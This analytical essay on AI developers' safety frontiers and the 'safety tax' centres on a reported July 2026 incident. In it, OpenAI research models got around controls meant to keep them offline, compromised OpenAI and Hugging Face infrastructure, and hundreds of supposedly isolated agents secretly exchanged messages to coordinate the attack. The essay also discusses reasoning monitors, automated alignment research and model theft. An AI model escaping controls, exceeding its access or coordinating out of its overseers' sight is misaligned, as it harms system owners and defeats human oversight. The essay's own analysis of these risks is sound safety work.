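In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of the infrastructure of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

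A rule that restricted only releases would not have prevented the breach. Keeping a system internal for longer can even increase the danger, a possibility that Fudenberg and Koh's extension with a deployment lag leaves out.

The breach also shows that a developer able to act safely may not do so. OpenAI had safeguards for its released products but didn't apply them in these tests. It later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The same model can therefore be above or below the safety frontier depending on which safeguards the developer uses. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test runs, if each run has a 1% chance of a breach, at least one breach is almost certain. If the chance per run is 100 times lower, the chance of at least one breach is about 10%.

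OpenAI also says that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But this claim is about the monitors it had in August, after it had studied the incident, and the July versions might have done worse. Good tools also don't help if nobody acts on the results. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs.

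In Carlsmith's diagram, risk evaluation reveals the two levels without changing them, so more testing can only help. But OpenAI reduced its safeguards to find out what its models could do, and the test itself caused harm. A developer that tests a dangerous system has to weigh what it will learn against the test's risk.

The incident is also a problem for tests that examine one copy of a model at a time. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR estimated that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI thinks the agents became far more capable by sharing their discoveries than any one of them would have been alone. A group of systems could therefore cross a capability threshold even if every member is below it.

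### More than one kind of disaster

A single accepted level of risk doesn't distinguish small disasters from large ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developer A has a 2% chance each year of causing $1bn of damage, and B has a 0.5% chance of causing $100bn. If the limit is a 1% chance of any disaster a year, A is past its safety frontier and B isn't, even though A's expected damage is $20m a year and B's is $500m. The risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues describe avoid this because each applies to one severity of harm. A developer then needs a separate limit, and so a separate safety frontier, for each severity.

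In many of the race models, the only kind of disaster ends the game, so developers never learn from an accident. But after the July breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed some of its most advanced training and required more monitoring. If smaller accidents make developers more cautious before a larger one happens, pacing may be easier to reach than the race models imply. But developers have to draw the right lesson. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later understood that it came from AI models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Better security would contain such a model without correcting its behaviour.

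### When AI does the safety research

The capability and safety frontiers are not independent, because AI systems can do research on both. Cotton-Barratt argues that this makes the safety tax for AI unusually changeable. Better AI might help with capability research, safety research and agreements between developers, whereas better solar panels do little to help people invent the next solar panel or negotiate a treaty.

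AI's effect on the tax depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Suppose a certain capability takes $100bn of capability work and $50bn of safety work, a tax of 50%. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the same work costs $10bn and $25bn, and the tax rises to 250%. With the multipliers swapped, the costs are $50bn and $5bn, and the tax falls to 10%.

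This can also change the best time to pause. Suppose a developer has a capability of 100 and a safety frontier of 95 that rises by half a point a month. Each point of capability above 100 adds 0.1 points a month to that rate, because stronger systems do more of the safety research. The developer wants a safe system of capability 105. It can pause until it is safe at 100 and then advance only as fast as the safety frontier allows, or it can go to 105 at one point a month and pause there. The table compares these plans, assuming a hazard of 0.2% a month per point of overshoot, and includes a case where the developer can elicit only a fifth of the extra research. All the figures are invented.

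| Extra safety research per point of capability | Plan | Months until safe at 105 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Pause first | 17 | 5% |
| 0.1 | Advance first | 11 | 9% |
| 0.02 | Pause first | 19 | 5% |
| 0.02 | Advance first | 17 | 14% |

With good elicitation, advancing first saves six months but nearly doubles the risk. With poor elicitation, it saves only two months and nearly triples the risk. A diagram in which the safety frontier rises at a fixed speed can't show this choice, because it assumes that safety research moves equally fast wherever the developer pauses.

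AI can already do some safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that tried to train known faults out of AI models, one fault at a time. The agents significantly reduced ten common faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the researchers had chosen benchmarks that showed whether a fix worked, so the agents didn't have to judge that for themselves.

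Much of alignment research has no such benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could therefore produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. Researchers can't directly measure whether a very advanced system is aligned, so they have to study substitutes. The paper also explains that the agents may make the same errors, because they share weights, training and data. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing the same flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%, but if they all make the same mistake, it is 20%. A developer that counted these as five separate checks would mistake its increased confidence for a rise in its safety frontier.

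### Where is the safety tax highest?

Cotton-Barratt compares three stages and expects the required tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. The comparison covers only existential risks, those that could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity.

At first, when AI systems are about as good as people at research and strategy, they have few ways to cause an existential disaster. They would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. They might try to influence a leading company from inside, but the company would control the hardware and could look for signs that they were trying.

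By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of AI safety. Developers may then know how to build systems that are safe by design and need little supervision.

At an intermediate stage, AI systems are already powerful enough to be very dangerous, and some kinds of research may be far more automated than others. Capability research may get ahead because it is easier to measure, and because safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgment that AI systems develop later. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about this and allows that safety research could get ahead instead.

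The July breach casts some doubt on the first stage. Agents that were not superintelligent used OpenAI's infrastructure in unauthorised ways for weeks before the company understood what was happening. A company that could look for such activity might still miss it. But the harm was far from existential, which fits the claim that early systems can do only limited damage. The breach suggests that the tax needed to prevent smaller disasters may peak earlier than the tax needed to prevent existential ones.

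The work on automated research supports the middle stage, since agents have done well when a benchmark defines success but may do badly otherwise. The late decline in the safety tax is less certain. If AI systems produce a subtly mistaken theory of safety, developers may stop doing safety work that is still needed. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a new type of AI could also make earlier safety work less relevant.

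If there is such a peak, the models in which the safety threshold rises at a constant speed are too optimistic about the middle stage, when each step in capability needs more safety work, and too pessimistic about the later stage.

The safety tax also varies between tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* suggests using expensive but very safe agents only for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If such an agent costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, using it for every task adds 900% to the cost, but using it for 1% of tasks adds only 9%. A developer could then more easily stay safe without losing to its rivals, as long as someone can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous. That may be difficult when agents stray from their assigned tasks, as they did in July.

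### The angle between safety and capability

The phrase "alignment tax" often refers to the capability that an AI model loses when its developer makes it safer, not to the developer's spending. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives this trade-off from geometry.

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving a point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes the model more capable. Safety training can move it by a distance of at most B, because the developer wants the model to stay close to the original. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

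safety gain = (capability change × cos α) + sin α × √(B² − capability change²).

With one capability, Young's tax rate is cos² α. The table gives some values for B = 10.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain if capability stays the same | Capability change if safety rises by the full 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0 | +10 |
| 60° | 25% | 8.7 | +5 |
| 90° | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 120° | 25% | 8.7 | −5 |
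| 180° | 100% | 0 | −10 |

At 90°, the developer can improve safety without affecting capability. In Young's equation, safety and capability rise together at 0° and conflict most at 180°, although Young describes 0° as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety reduces capability. The tax rate is the same at 0° and 180° because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are tied together, but doesn't show whether improving safety reduces capability.

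Young also divides the tax into two parts. The first arises because a model of limited size has to fit unrelated capabilities into the same space. This part is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions, so 40 capabilities in 4,000 dimensions give a tax of about 1%. Doubling the dimensions halves it, unless the number of capabilities also doubles. The second part remains however large the model is, because the capabilities overlap. For instance, writing persuasively and manipulating people may draw on the same understanding of a reader. A larger model could therefore reduce the tax on some capabilities and not on others.

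Safety can have several directions too, such as being harmless and being helpful. Young claims that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety goals. Suppose the goals are at right angles, and each point gained on one raises a capability by 0.6, while each point gained on the other lowers it by 0.6. With B = 10, both goals can gain 7.1 points at once. Holding the capability fixed lowers the most that either could gain alone from 10 to 8. Each goal can then reach 88% of its maximum instead of 71%, but only because the maximum is lower. Both still gain 7.1 points, and an extra restriction can't make larger gains possible.

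Young reports no new experiments and doesn't claim that earlier results confirm the theory. The equations apply only to small changes near the original model, and they describe its average behaviour, not its behaviour under attack. The angle can also change. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) presents a training method that periodically recalculates the capability directions because they can shift during training.

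An angle describes one model at one time, while a developer's position depends on all its systems and how it handles them. A developer might have a model with an angle of 90° and still be past its safety frontier because it never did the safety training. Another might have a model with a bad angle but keep it safe by monitoring it closely and limiting what it can do. Young also takes the safety direction as given. If researchers choose the wrong direction, they can move the model a long way along it without reducing its capability or making it any safer.

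### Theft, copying and shared research

Stealing a model can move a developer's capability frontier suddenly, without any research. Suppose C, whose best system has a capability of 85, steals A's system, which has a capability of 100. By definition, C is now level with A. But C has gained the system without the knowledge needed to build it, so A may still reach 101 much sooner. In a race model that tracks only the lead, the two would be equal rivals from then on.

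Copying can also separate a system from the precautions that made it safe. Suppose A has a safety frontier of 95, and 10 of those points come from monitoring and access controls that stay with A. A system of capability 94 is safe while A runs it, but 9 points too capable to be safe when run by someone who has only the model. A's true safety frontier therefore depends on how likely the model is to be stolen, and a safety test at A's offices wouldn't reveal the problem.

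Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and whoever downloads it chooses its safeguards. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon have capabilities comparable to those of the models in the July breach.

Shared research shifts many developers' frontiers at once, and not always in the intended direction. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* says most AI research has implications for both capability and safety. It argues against a colleague's worry that almost any safety research published now could do harm because future AI systems will read it.

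Suppose a published method for making AI systems more reliable raises every developer's safety frontier by two points. If it also makes their systems three points more capable, every overshoot grows by one point while leads stay the same. If developers instead use the method only to make their existing systems safer, every overshoot shrinks by two points. The same method could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on how developers use it.
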